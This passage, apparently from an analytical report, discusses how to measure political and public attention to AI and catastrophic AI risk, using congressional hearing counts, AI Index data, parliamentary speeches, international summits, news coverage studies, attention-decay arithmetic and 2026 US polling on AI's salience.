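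The whole dataset has 425 witness appearances at 107 hearings. Its stated cut-off is 30 January 2025, four weeks into the 119th Congress, but it includes 102 witnesses from 2025. The date is probably a misprint for January 2026.

The mix of witnesses also changed. The table shows the percentage from each sector in each Congress.

| Congress | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
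| 115th (2017–18) | 26 | 13 | 35 | 26 |
| 116th (2019–20) | 35 | 19 | 17 | 30 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 19 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| 118th (2023–24) | 25 | 27 | 15 | 33 |
| 119th (from 2025) | 15 | 37 | 10 | 38 |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in the latest Congress, at 37 percent. The "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, is slightly larger at 38 percent. With 102 witnesses in 2025, the difference is about one person. The early percentages deserve even less weight, since there were only five witnesses in 2017.

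Some of the witnesses in the "other" column probably work for organisations whose staff are already in the count of direct effort. If the estimator includes witnesses' preparation time in the price of a hearing, she should leave these witnesses out to avoid double counting.

The report divides the hearings into 12 subject areas. General AI governance drew the most witnesses across both chambers, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. The table gives the House figures and the major topic that a Policy Agendas coder would probably choose.

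| Subject | House witnesses, 2017–25 | Probable Policy Agendas topic |
|---|---|---|
| General AI governance | 60 | Technology |
| National security and defence | 49 | Defence |
| Finance and economic policy | 36 | Domestic commerce |
| Research and innovation | 30 | Technology |
| Government modernisation | 29 | Government operations |
| User risks, rights and protections | 20 | Commerce, civil rights or technology |
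| Privacy and legal | 18 | Civil rights or technology |
| Education and workforce | 15 | Education or labour |
| Health and biomedical AI | 9 | Health |
| Industry and commerce | 8 | Domestic commerce |
| Transport and autonomous systems | 6 | Transport |
| Energy | 3 | Energy |

The two subjects that clearly belong to technology account for 90 of the House's 283 AI witnesses, or 32 percent. Adding user risks and privacy raises the share to 45 percent. So more than half of the witnesses appeared on subjects that the single-code rule would probably place outside technology.

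The House has been more active than the Senate on most subjects. Finance drew 36 witnesses in the House and 3 in the Senate, and national security drew 49 and 25. The counts were closer for general governance, at 60 and 53, and equal for health, at 9 each. Catastrophic risk is not one of the 12 subjects, so testimony about it is spread across several of them.

### Counting witnesses or counting hearings

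Counting witnesses instead of hearings gives more weight to hearings with large panels. Suppose Congress holds 20 AI hearings with three witnesses each in one year, and 15 with five each in the next. The number of hearings falls by a quarter, while the number of witnesses rises from 60 to 75. Either count could be the better measure of attention. Larger panels take more preparation and may bring in more points of view, but members of Congress set aside time for fewer hearings in the second year.

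The AI Index counts each appearance separately, so a person who testifies three times is counted three times. Differences between the chambers may partly reflect how many witnesses each usually invites.

Counting each witness as a hearing would inflate the estimate about fourfold. AI hearings had four witnesses on average, so the 102 witnesses in 2025 suggest about 26 hearings. At the illustrative price of $400,000 a hearing, that comes to about $10 million before any adjustment for risk share or consequence. Applying the same price to each witness would give $41 million.

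At the earlier estimate of a third of a working year per hearing, the 26 hearings amount to under nine working years. That total includes all AI hearings, only some of which concern catastrophe.

Lawmakers also discuss AI outside formal hearings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held in April 2026. Members raised their own worries, including that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and the discussion turned to existential fears. A dataset of hearings may leave out a roundtable, and a count of witnesses would record little of this one because the members did much of the talking.

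### Why the 2025 and 2026 editions don't join up

The AI Index's new figures for Congress can't be added to its older ones to make a longer series, because the two editions measure different things and neither gives a way to convert between them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts mentions of AI in committee reports, the documents that committees publish on legislation and investigations, and has no witness series. It counted 136 mentions in the 118th Congress, up 84 percent from about 74 in the previous one.

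The problem is clearest in the counts of national laws, although they look easier to combine because both editions give a total per country from 2016.

| Country | 2025 edition, laws passed 2016–24 | 2026 edition, laws passed 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Russia's running total of AI laws fell by 15 between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Stanford HAI's AI Index, even though the later edition covers an extra year, because Stanford HAI changed its method. It warns readers that the numbers may differ. For the 2025 edition, it searched the full text of laws in 116 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. This included laws that mention AI only in passing, such as a French law on access to cultural works that allows a regulator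 to use AI against online piracy. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 countries and uses a system based on the Gemini model to judge whether a law is really about AI.

The rises are just as doubtful as the falls, which are easier to spot. Japan's total went from 4 to 10, and these figures don't show how many of the extra six are new laws and how many the old search had missed. Joining the two series would show a surge in Japanese lawmaking that may be partly due to the change of software.

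The counts of AI laws in American states seem consistent between editions. California had 42 in the 2025 edition and passed 20 in 2025, which matches the new total of 62, and the sums also work for Texas and New York. An estimator can quickly run this check on any series before extending it, but passing it doesn't show that the series is complete. According to the 2026 edition's main text, the state tracker includes only laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", but according to its appendix, the team also added laws without the phrase from another tracker. A reader can't tell how many laws on, say, automated decisions or synthetic media are in the total.

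The editions also differ on grant funding, which an estimator may want to count too. The 2025 edition puts American grants related to AI at $19.7 billion for 2013 to 2023. The 2026 edition puts them at $10.8 billion for the same years, mainly because the team now counts a grant's money only from the point at which AI first appears in it. Adding 2024 raises the new total to $15.9 billion, still well below the old total through 2023.

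### Bills in Congress

Stanford HAI counted 171 AI-related bills in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2022. Only four passed both chambers in 2024. The 2026 edition of its report dropped this series, so the counts end in 2024.

The three measures of congressional activity grew at very different rates over the same period. The number of witnesses grew sevenfold between 2022 and 2023, while the number of bills took two years to triple, and mentions in committee reports nearly doubled from one Congress to the next. A forecast of future spending based on attention would therefore depend on which measure it used.

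Bills are also a less consistent unit than hearings. Members often introduce the same text in both chambers and bring back failed bills in the next Congress, so one proposal can add several bills to the count. Conversely, a very large bill such as the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year, absorbs many smaller bills, some on AI, but counts as one. Stanford HAI warns that its count of laws is probably too low for this reason.

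A total also doesn't show whether bills would add or remove rules. The number of AI-related federal regulations, for example, fell only from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most, with 14. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued 28, including an order to remove rules that the new administration saw as barriers to American AI. An estimate based only on the totals would miss this change.

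For 2026, lists of hearings are easier to find than totals. The *Hearings* page shows meetings as committees schedule them, but its maintainers say coverage is partial because some committees' meetings do not appear in the official data feed. Its May entries included a session on partnerships between banks and financial technology firms, in a subcommittee with AI in its name. To count 2026 hearings from such a list, an estimator would have to remove unrelated entries, such as a hearing on court-packing, and search the committees' own schedules for missing ones.

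Hearings and bills also overlap, because committees hold many hearings to consider particular bills. An estimator who adds the two totals may count the same work twice. The Policy Agendas records mark each hearing that mentions a bill by number or name, and since the 2009 volume they have also listed the bills. The estimator can use these lists to match hearings to bills, then count a bill and its hearing as one event or give each a smaller weight.

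## Counting speeches, ministerial statements and news coverage

Speeches, ministerial statements and news stories take less effort to produce than legislation, so there are far more of them to count. A member of parliament can bring up AI in a debate on farming without any committee scheduling a hearing, and a minister can announce a priority months before anyone drafts a bill. New issues therefore tend to appear early in speeches and news coverage. But a count may treat a passing remark the same as a full day's debate, and the interest behind them often fades within months.

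### Mentions in parliament

The most widely quoted count comes from the 2025 AI Index. Stanford HAI found 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 2024, up 21.3 percent from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 figure. The series covers 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao.

Each "mention" in this series is one parliamentary session. The team searched each parliament's published minutes for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted every session in which the phrase came up at least once. A session in which a minister lists artificial intelligence among ten growth industries therefore counts the same as one in which members spend six hours debating whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The total doesn't measure how long anyone spoke, what they wanted or how serious they thought the danger was.

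An estimator could read a sample of sessions to find out how much time each spent on AI. Suppose that in 100 sessions, 80 contain a remark of 15 seconds, 15 contain a ten-minute exchange and five contain a two-hour debate. The five debates account for 78 percent of the 770 minutes of talk about AI, but a count of sessions gives them only 5 percent of the weight.

Counting sessions also limits how high the total can go. Once AI comes up in nearly every session, the total stops rising however long the debates become, and a parliament that publishes minutes for more sessions can reach a higher total. This may partly explain why Spain had 314 mentions in 2024, a sixth of the world total, while Ireland came second with 145. For China, the team could search only the premier's annual report to the National People's Congress.

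The series is also hard to extend. A summary of the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, gives 2,175 mentions for 2023, while the 2025 edition gives 1,557 for the same year. The newer figure is 28 percent lower, although Stanford HAI describes the effect of its new counting method as minor. Comparing the old figure for 2023 with the new one for 2024 would show a 13 percent fall instead of a 21 percent rise. The 2026 edition has no such series, so the count stops in 2024.

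Researchers can learn more by counting speeches on AI as a share of all speeches. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They searched in many languages for speeches on AI and work, then used a language model to code how each speaker expected AI to affect workers and what the speaker wanted done about it. Speeches on AI and work increased over the period but still made up less than 1 percent of all speeches in 2026. AI can therefore come up in many sessions while taking up very little of a parliament's time.

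Their coding also covers the responses that speakers proposed, of which 55 percent were to support and invest in AI adoption and 22 percent were to regulate or restrict it. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to describe AI as an opportunity, even after the researchers allowed for party type, country and year. A change of government could therefore change the tone of ministerial speeches without changing how much ministers talk about AI. Chueri and Törnberg studied only speeches about AI and work, but the same method would suit speeches on catastrophic risk.

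Another approach is to record what parliaments do rather than what their members say. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) is a monthly record of inquiries, resolutions, reports and working groups on AI, and by May 2026 it listed such actions in 68 countries. An inquiry takes far more effort than a remark, so it is better evidence that a parliament is taking AI seriously, but a list of countries doesn't show how much time any of them spent on AI.

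### Set-piece addresses

Some annual speeches leave little room for minor subjects. Examples are the State of the Union address in the United States, the King's Speech in Britain, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, and budget speeches. Researchers at the Policy Agendas Project split each State of the Union address into short statements and give each statement a topic code. The share of statements on a topic measures how much of the address the president gave to it. Because the occasion is the same every year, these shares are easier to compare over time than a count of all speeches.

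Counting words can understate important promises, because they can be short. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said in one sentence that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. That sentence was a tiny share of the speech, although few governments had made such a promise. But the bill to do this stalled, so giving the sentence a large weight would also have been wrong. Some speeches also commit money. In his February 2024 budget speech, Singapore's finance minister allocated over $1 billion across five years to AI computing, talent and industry, according to Stanford HAI. The money makes the speech strong evidence of attention to AI, but none of those three purposes is safety.

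### From the AI Safety Summit to the AI Impact Summit

A series of international summits shows how attention to AI can grow while attention to its dangers shrinks. Britain hosted the first, and later hosts continued the series under new names.

| Summit | Date | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
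| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Several governments agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes |

The subject changed between the Bletchley Park and Paris summits, so the rough doubling in signatures does not show that the issue was gaining ground. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. In Transformer, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described the shift as a radical change of focus. Her possible explanations include changes of government, more urgent priorities and a growing sense that countries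 are competing over AI.

Summit names are weak evidence on their own, because official work on safety continued elsewhere. The network agreed in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with over $11 million pledged for research. In September 2025, according to Stanford HAI, California enacted a law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. All four summits came before the AI incidents of July 2026, which drew a new wave of official attention. The sequence of summits supports the narrower conclusion that heads of government spent less of their time together on safety in 2025 than in 2023.

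An estimator can score a summit by coding its declaration the same way as a State of the Union address and using the share of statements on catastrophic harm. The score should exclude institutes that came out of the summit if their staff and budgets are already counted as direct effort.

### Measuring news coverage

Researchers commonly measure news attention in three ways. The oldest is the front-page count, which records the subject of every front-page story in one or two major newspapers. A front page has room for only a few stories, so a place on it shows that editors preferred the subject to many others. But this measure misses most coverage, and it is less useful now that many readers never see a printed page.

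Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, used the Media Cloud database to search coverage from January 2025 to June 2026 in more than 1,600 English-language outlets. About 10 percent of stories mentioned AI and about 2 percent mentioned climate change. Unlike raw counts, these shares correct for the total amount of news.

Researchers can also download every article that matches a list of keywords and then analyse the text, but most matches may not be about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They then had a language model name the three central topics of each article, and kept only the 8,924 articles (19 percent) where AI was one of them. On 100 articles they had labelled by hand, this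 filter scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

If the same proportion held for Simon's outlets, about 2 percent of their stories would be about AI, rather than 10 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of outlets differ. The filter would also shrink the figure for climate change, but nobody has measured by how much.

Piper and Pearman's results also show why negative coverage is a poor stand-in for attention to risk. They estimated that about 33 percent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were also negative. North American articles on AI were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, and adjusting for negative tone cut this gap to 5 points. The study doesn't separate catastrophic risk from other reasons for caution.

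### How much coverage concerns catastrophe

Fewer content analyses separate long-term or existential risk from other themes. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) does so for opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers. A keyword search covering 2000 to October 2023 returned 318 pieces. The team read them all and judged that only 74 were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 between them and coded each as long-term risk, short-term risk or no risk, counting a risk only if it was part of the core argument.

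Of the 74 pieces, 11 fell under long-term risk, 31 under short-term risk and 32 under no risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. No politician or NGO wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and without him the share would fall from 15 percent to 10 percent. The computer scientists in the sample wrote mostly about short-term risk and never about long-term risk.

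Only one person apparently coded each piece, so there is no measure of how often coders would have agreed. The categories also depend partly on timing. Long-term risk meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, and short-term risk meant concrete, present problems. A warning that criminals could use today's models to design a pathogen might well count as short-term, although it concerns catastrophic risk.

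For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 terms and collected over 1.2 million links from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national outlets with a rating for political bias. After removing paywalled articles and dead links, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories.

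Existential risk came up in 7.2 percent of the articles that reported harms, compared with 51 percent for societal risks such as job losses and deception. Existential risk came up in about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 articles. In a test on 1,060 summaries that two team members had coded by hand, GPT-4o found 95 percent of the existential ones, and 75 percent of its existential labels were correct. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of all articles to about 2.2 percent, but the correction is rough because the test included only 38 existential summaries.

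The "existential threats" category is also narrower than catastrophic AI risk. The researchers filed articles about AI helping people build chemical or biological weapons under content safety, alongside abusive and sexual material. The category's definition, as printed with their instructions to GPT-4o, is about unequal access to AI, which looks like a copying error. GPT-4o probably relied on the category's name instead.

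The two studies give very different shares depending on what the estimator divides by.

| Articles in the denominator | Number | Share on long-term or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish opinion pieces that matched the search | 318 | 3.5% |
| Swedish pieces really about AI | 74 | 15% |
| Swedish pieces that argued about a risk | 42 | 26% |
| Articles in 27 countries that matched the search | 42,853 | 2.8% |
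| Articles in 27 countries that reported harms | 16,312 | 7.2% |

An estimator has to choose the share that fits her count. If she starts with every article that mentions AI, a share of around 3 percent is suitable, and using 26 percent would overstate attention to catastrophe more than sevenfold.

Other studies suggest the same but don't measure the share of coverage devoted to catastrophic risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news in six countries and found that outlets emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found that they wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Most of this evidence predates the incidents of July 2026, and the share may have risen since.

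### How attention fades

In a 1972 essay on public interest in the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described a typical pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, specialists worry about a problem but the public doesn't notice it. A dramatic event then causes public alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored, or as another issue draws their attention. In the final stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm often survive.

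Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, its causes also benefited many people, and it was no longer exciting in itself. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions, since no AI catastrophe has happened and many people find AI useful. It fits the third less well because companies keep releasing more capable models.

Baumgartner and Jones offered a different account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which preceded their work on scarce attention. They argued that policy and attention stay almost the same for long periods and then change suddenly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Most yearly changes are tiny and a few are enormous, with little in between. A jump may also leave attention permanently higher, whereas Downs expected most of it to fade.

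So far, attention to AI as a whole looks more like a lasting rise than a brief spike. Congressional AI hearings still had more than five times as many witnesses in 2025 as in 2022, and Simon found that the share of stories mentioning AI stayed close to 10 percent for a year and a half. Attention to particular risks seems less steady. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted news reports of harm from AI into 14 themes. Some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking one, and others came and went. The OECD also notes that coverage of AI incidents seems to be growing but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

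### Averaging a spike over a year

A count taken just after a shock can give a very inaccurate picture of attention over the year. For example, members of a parliament might normally make 10 speeches a month about catastrophic AI risk, but make 90 in January after an AI system causes a serious accident. If the 80 extra speeches then halve every month, the monthly totals are 90, 50, 30, 20, 15 and so on, falling back towards 10.

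Over the year, members make 120 ordinary speeches and about 160 extra ones, for a total of about 280, or 23 a month. Multiplying January's count by 12 would give 1,080, nearly four times the true number. Multiplying December's count the same way would give about 120, less than half the true number.

The size of the error depends on the half-life, the time the extra attention takes to fall by half. If h is the half-life in months,

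extra speeches in the year = 80 × (1 − 2^(−12/h)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/h))

| Half-life | Speeches in the year | Average per month | Error from multiplying the peak by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 227 | 19 | 4.8 times too high |
| 1 month | 280 | 23 | 3.9 times too high |
| 3 months | 484 | 40 | 2.2 times too high |
| 6 months | 670 | 56 | 1.6 times too high |

The value of attention in dollars or working years will be too high by the same factor.

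Annual totals also depend on when in the year an event happens. If the accident happened in November, only two months of extra speeches would fall within that year. With a half-life of one month, the total would be 240 instead of 280, and the other 40 would count towards the following year. The Bletchley Park summit took place in November 2023, so a total for 2023 would miss much of any discussion that followed it. Counting the 12 months after the event avoids this.

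An annual average suits estimates that treat attention as a substitute for dedicated work, because they depend on how much officials did over the year. It is less suitable when attention is treated as a complement. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, work on a policy proposal would be worth about 50 percent more in January, with 90 speeches, than in a month with the average of 23. Someone deciding when to publish a draft law needs the monthly figures.

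To estimate a half-life, an analyst needs weekly or monthly data, which news databases can supply but the AI Index's annual totals can't. Suppose that after an accident, coverage falls from 90 articles a month to 30 in three months, and the normal level is 10. The excess has halved twice, from 80 to 20, so the half-life is a month and a half. But if the accident has permanently raised the normal level to 20, the excess has fallen from 70 to 10, and the half-life is only about a month. The analyst can't tell which estimate is right until coverage stops falling.

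## Measuring how much voters care about AI

Counts of speeches and news stories record what politicians and journalists choose to talk about, so researchers use polls to find out what voters think. Poll results on AI can differ widely depending on whether the question measures salience or concern. In April 2026, 1 percent of American voters picked AI as the country's biggest issue, which is a measure of salience. In September, 73 percent of American adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. An estimator who wants a figure for mass attention (attention from the general public) has to know which kind of question produced it.

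### Types of question

Open questions come closest to measuring salience because people answer in their own words, without the pollster suggesting issues. Between 6 and 12 July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues drew 29 percent of answers, government ethics 9 percent and immigration 7 percent. Pew listed every answer that reached 4 percent, and AI was not among them.

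Analysts then have to sort the answers into categories, which creates the same difficulty as coding hearings. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters for their most important issue in May, 11 percent said Iran, 10 percent foreign policy and 3 percent war. The analysts combined these into 24 percent, just behind the economy at 28 percent. If they had kept the three separate, Iran would have ranked below "politics", which got 15 percent. Similarly, a voter who complains that a data centre has raised her electricity bill could count under energy, the cost of living or AI.

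Closed lists are quicker to process but limit the answers. In the February survey behind Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), 1,061 likely voters chose their most important issue from a list of eight. The list included energy policy and climate change but not AI, so even voters who cared most about AI could not choose it.

A forced ranking makes people choose between issues and put their choices in order. In April, Puck (2026), a political news company, gave voters a list of 16 issues and asked which was the biggest and which was the second biggest. One percent put AI first and 2 percent put it second, while 46 percent put the cost of living first or second. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a looser version, in which people pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

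With ratings, people judge each issue separately and don't have to choose between them. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a survey of 1,119 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (together, AP-NORC) ran on 8–12 October. In it, 85 percent named the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. These figures add up to 337 percent, so the average person named more than three of the five issues.

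Questions about worry or support involve no comparison with other issues, so they measure concern or support and not salience.

### Importance and problems

In a 2005 paper, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that the standard question about the country's most important problem mixes up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the time. A voter who thinks managing the economy is a government's most important job may still name something else during a boom. His later study with Jennings showed that asking about the most important "issue" has the same fault.

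Polls in 2026 fit his argument. After the United States went to war with Iran in February, the war was the top answer to Napolitan's open question for several weeks before the economy returned to first place. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, reports that petrol prices then jumped 9.1 percent in September and that energy cost 20.4 percent more than a year earlier. AI's low rank that autumn partly reflects these more urgent problems. If peace and cheaper petrol moved AI up the list, that wouldn't mean anyone cared more about it.

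Catastrophic AI risk scores especially low on this kind of question because the catastrophe hasn't happened. A voter could think that preventing one is among the government's most important duties and still not call it a problem today. This matters more to an estimator who uses this year's figure to forecast next year's than to one who wants to know how much pressure politicians feel now, since that pressure depends on what voters are thinking about, whatever the reason.

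### AI's place before the midterms

*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led in Gallup's survey before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes, Gallup interviewed registered voters on 1–19 October, and 47 percent rated the situation in Iran as extremely important to their vote. The figure for building data centres was 30 percent, but data centres are only one part of the politics of AI and have little to do with the risk of catastrophe.

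AP-NORC's October poll also asked what the next Congress should do. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority. That share was about the same as for investigating the Trump administration, but far below the shares for lowering the cost of living (about eight in ten) and ending the war (about seven in ten).

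Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,765 adults in the five days before the election. Lange (2026), in *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*, reports that 48 percent of registered voters chose the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26 percent chose democratic norms and 13 percent chose immigration. The remaining 13 percent chose another issue or gave no answer. In the same poll, 42 percent said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue.

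The table compares the results for AI as a whole.

| What respondents had to do | Poll | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the biggest issue, from 16 | Puck, April | 1% | Cost of living, 27% |
| Name the two biggest issues, from 16 | Puck, April | 3% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Name one issue in their own words | Pew Research Center, July | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Pick five priorities | Navigator Research, October | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% |
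| Say which issues are among the most important | AP-NORC, October | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Rate new AI laws as a priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October | About 40% | Lowering the cost of living, about 80% |

More voters pick AI when doing so means giving up fewer other issues. Timing explains part of the difference, because the first three results come from April and July. Navigator Research has asked its question repeatedly, and the share picking AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Even if Puck's 1 percent also tripled over the year, AI would be the first choice of only about 3 percent of voters.

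Congressional staff had a fairly accurate idea in the spring of how much voters cared about AI. In the April survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent of senior staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93 percent for inflation.

Far more voters support regulation than give AI this kind of priority. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters conducted over six days ending on 5 October, 57 percent said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Among Democrats, 80 percent supported stricter regulation, as did 61 percent of Republicans.

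Support for regulation and salience can also change at different rates. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who wanted more AI regulation rose only from 60 to 66 percent in Navigator Research's polls, while the share who picked AI as a priority tripled. Most people who wanted more regulation in October had probably wanted it all along, but AI came to mind more often than before.

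### What people have in mind

Voters who call AI important may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills, their children's homework or human extinction. In the early October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for competition from foreign workers and 60 percent for illegal immigration. According to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same poll, 62 percent worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and 56 percent supported limits on building data centres.

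The results for jobs and control were closer together in AP-NORC's late-September survey of 2,140 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

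Since people could rate everything highly, these figures don't show which worry matters most to them. Navigator Research asked people to choose their top two concerns from a list:

- 44 percent chose safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity.
- 35 percent chose the economy, including job losses and a possible crash.
- 35 percent chose society, including fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to develop skills.

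The 44 percent is an upper limit on the share who had catastrophe among their top two concerns. The true share could be much lower, because the category covers scam phone calls as well as human extinction.

For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 adults on 24–27 September whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI, and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. This is evidence that the public worries more about misuse than loss of control, but someone can be more worried about one than the other without being very worried about either.

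In the same poll, 72 percent opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Much of this opposition is probably unrelated to catastrophic risk, although it could still slow AI development. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact grew over the year.

None of these results shows why 21 percent of Navigator Research's respondents made AI a priority. People who care most about an issue may have different reasons from everyone else. To find out, a pollster could ask those who choose AI, "What about AI concerns you most?", and code the answers. The share who describe mass harm would be the risk share for public salience.

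### Order, panels and wording

The order of questions can change the answers. If a pollster asks ten questions about AI and then asks what the most important issue is, some people will say AI because they have just been thinking about it. Salience questions should therefore come early. In The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,685 American citizens on 9–11 November, the question on the most important issue came second, after one on the direction of the country. Pollsters can also vary the order of the issues on a list, as Puck did, so that no issue always benefits from being at the top.

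ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) warn that differences from their older results may be due to their switch from telephone interviews to online questionnaires. People on the phone had to volunteer that they had no opinion, but online they can select that answer or skip the question. The source of the online sample also matters. This poll and AP-NORC's use panels recruited by random sampling, while many cheaper polls use people who signed up themselves.

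People who volunteer for polls may spend more time online and use AI more than others do, which could make polls understate worry about AI. In Navigator Research's poll, 26 percent of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58 percent of people who used it rarely or never. If frequent users were half the population but 70 percent of a sample, the anxious share would come out about six points too low, unless the pollster corrected for the imbalance.

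Wording probably affects the results more than the sponsor's politics does, because almost everybody finds "guardrails" sensible while "regulation" puts some people off. Quinnipiac found that 91 percent of adults thought it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Although Navigator Research is a progressive group that publishes advice on political messaging, it got the lowest of the three figures, 66 percent, when it asked whether people wanted more regulation.

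Small changes to the answer options can matter as much. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39 percent of adults in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll two weeks later, the figure was 49 percent, a difference too large to be due to chance alone.

Labels on a rating scale can also cause confusion. Khatib reports that 50 percent rate the economy "extremely important" and 50 percent rate health care that way, then applies the same label to a Pew figure of 84 percent for the economy. But Pew's own report, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig 2026), uses "very important", which is easier to agree with. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that concern about the economy had surged.

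### Which answers predict votes and letters

Questions that make people choose should predict votes better than questions about worry, because elections also make people choose. There is older evidence that strength of feeling matters too. The psychologist Jon Krosnick found, in research on American presidential elections published in 1988, that people's policy views were more closely linked to their preferred candidate when the issue was personally important to them. The AP-NORC figure of 35 percent is a weaker guide because, as EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) points out, the question did not measure how strongly an issue affected anyone's choice.

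Two other results suggest that AI decided few votes in 2026. In Lange's figures, 48 percent of voters thought of their ballot as a vote against Trump and 25 percent as a vote for him. Voters who care about AI also need to see a difference between the parties on it before it can decide their vote. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 49 percent trusted neither party on AI, the highest such figure for any of the 13 issues, followed by corruption at 41 percent. Voters who care about AI may find it easier to put pressure on their representatives than to change their votes.

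Letters to legislators depend on a small group of people who care a great deal. One percent of American adults is about 2.7 million people. If one in a hundred of them wrote to their House representative, each representative would receive about 60 letters. A majority who mildly favour regulation might send fewer. The best predictor of future letters is probably whether people have already contacted an official about AI, which pollsters can ask.

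### A polling figure for the count

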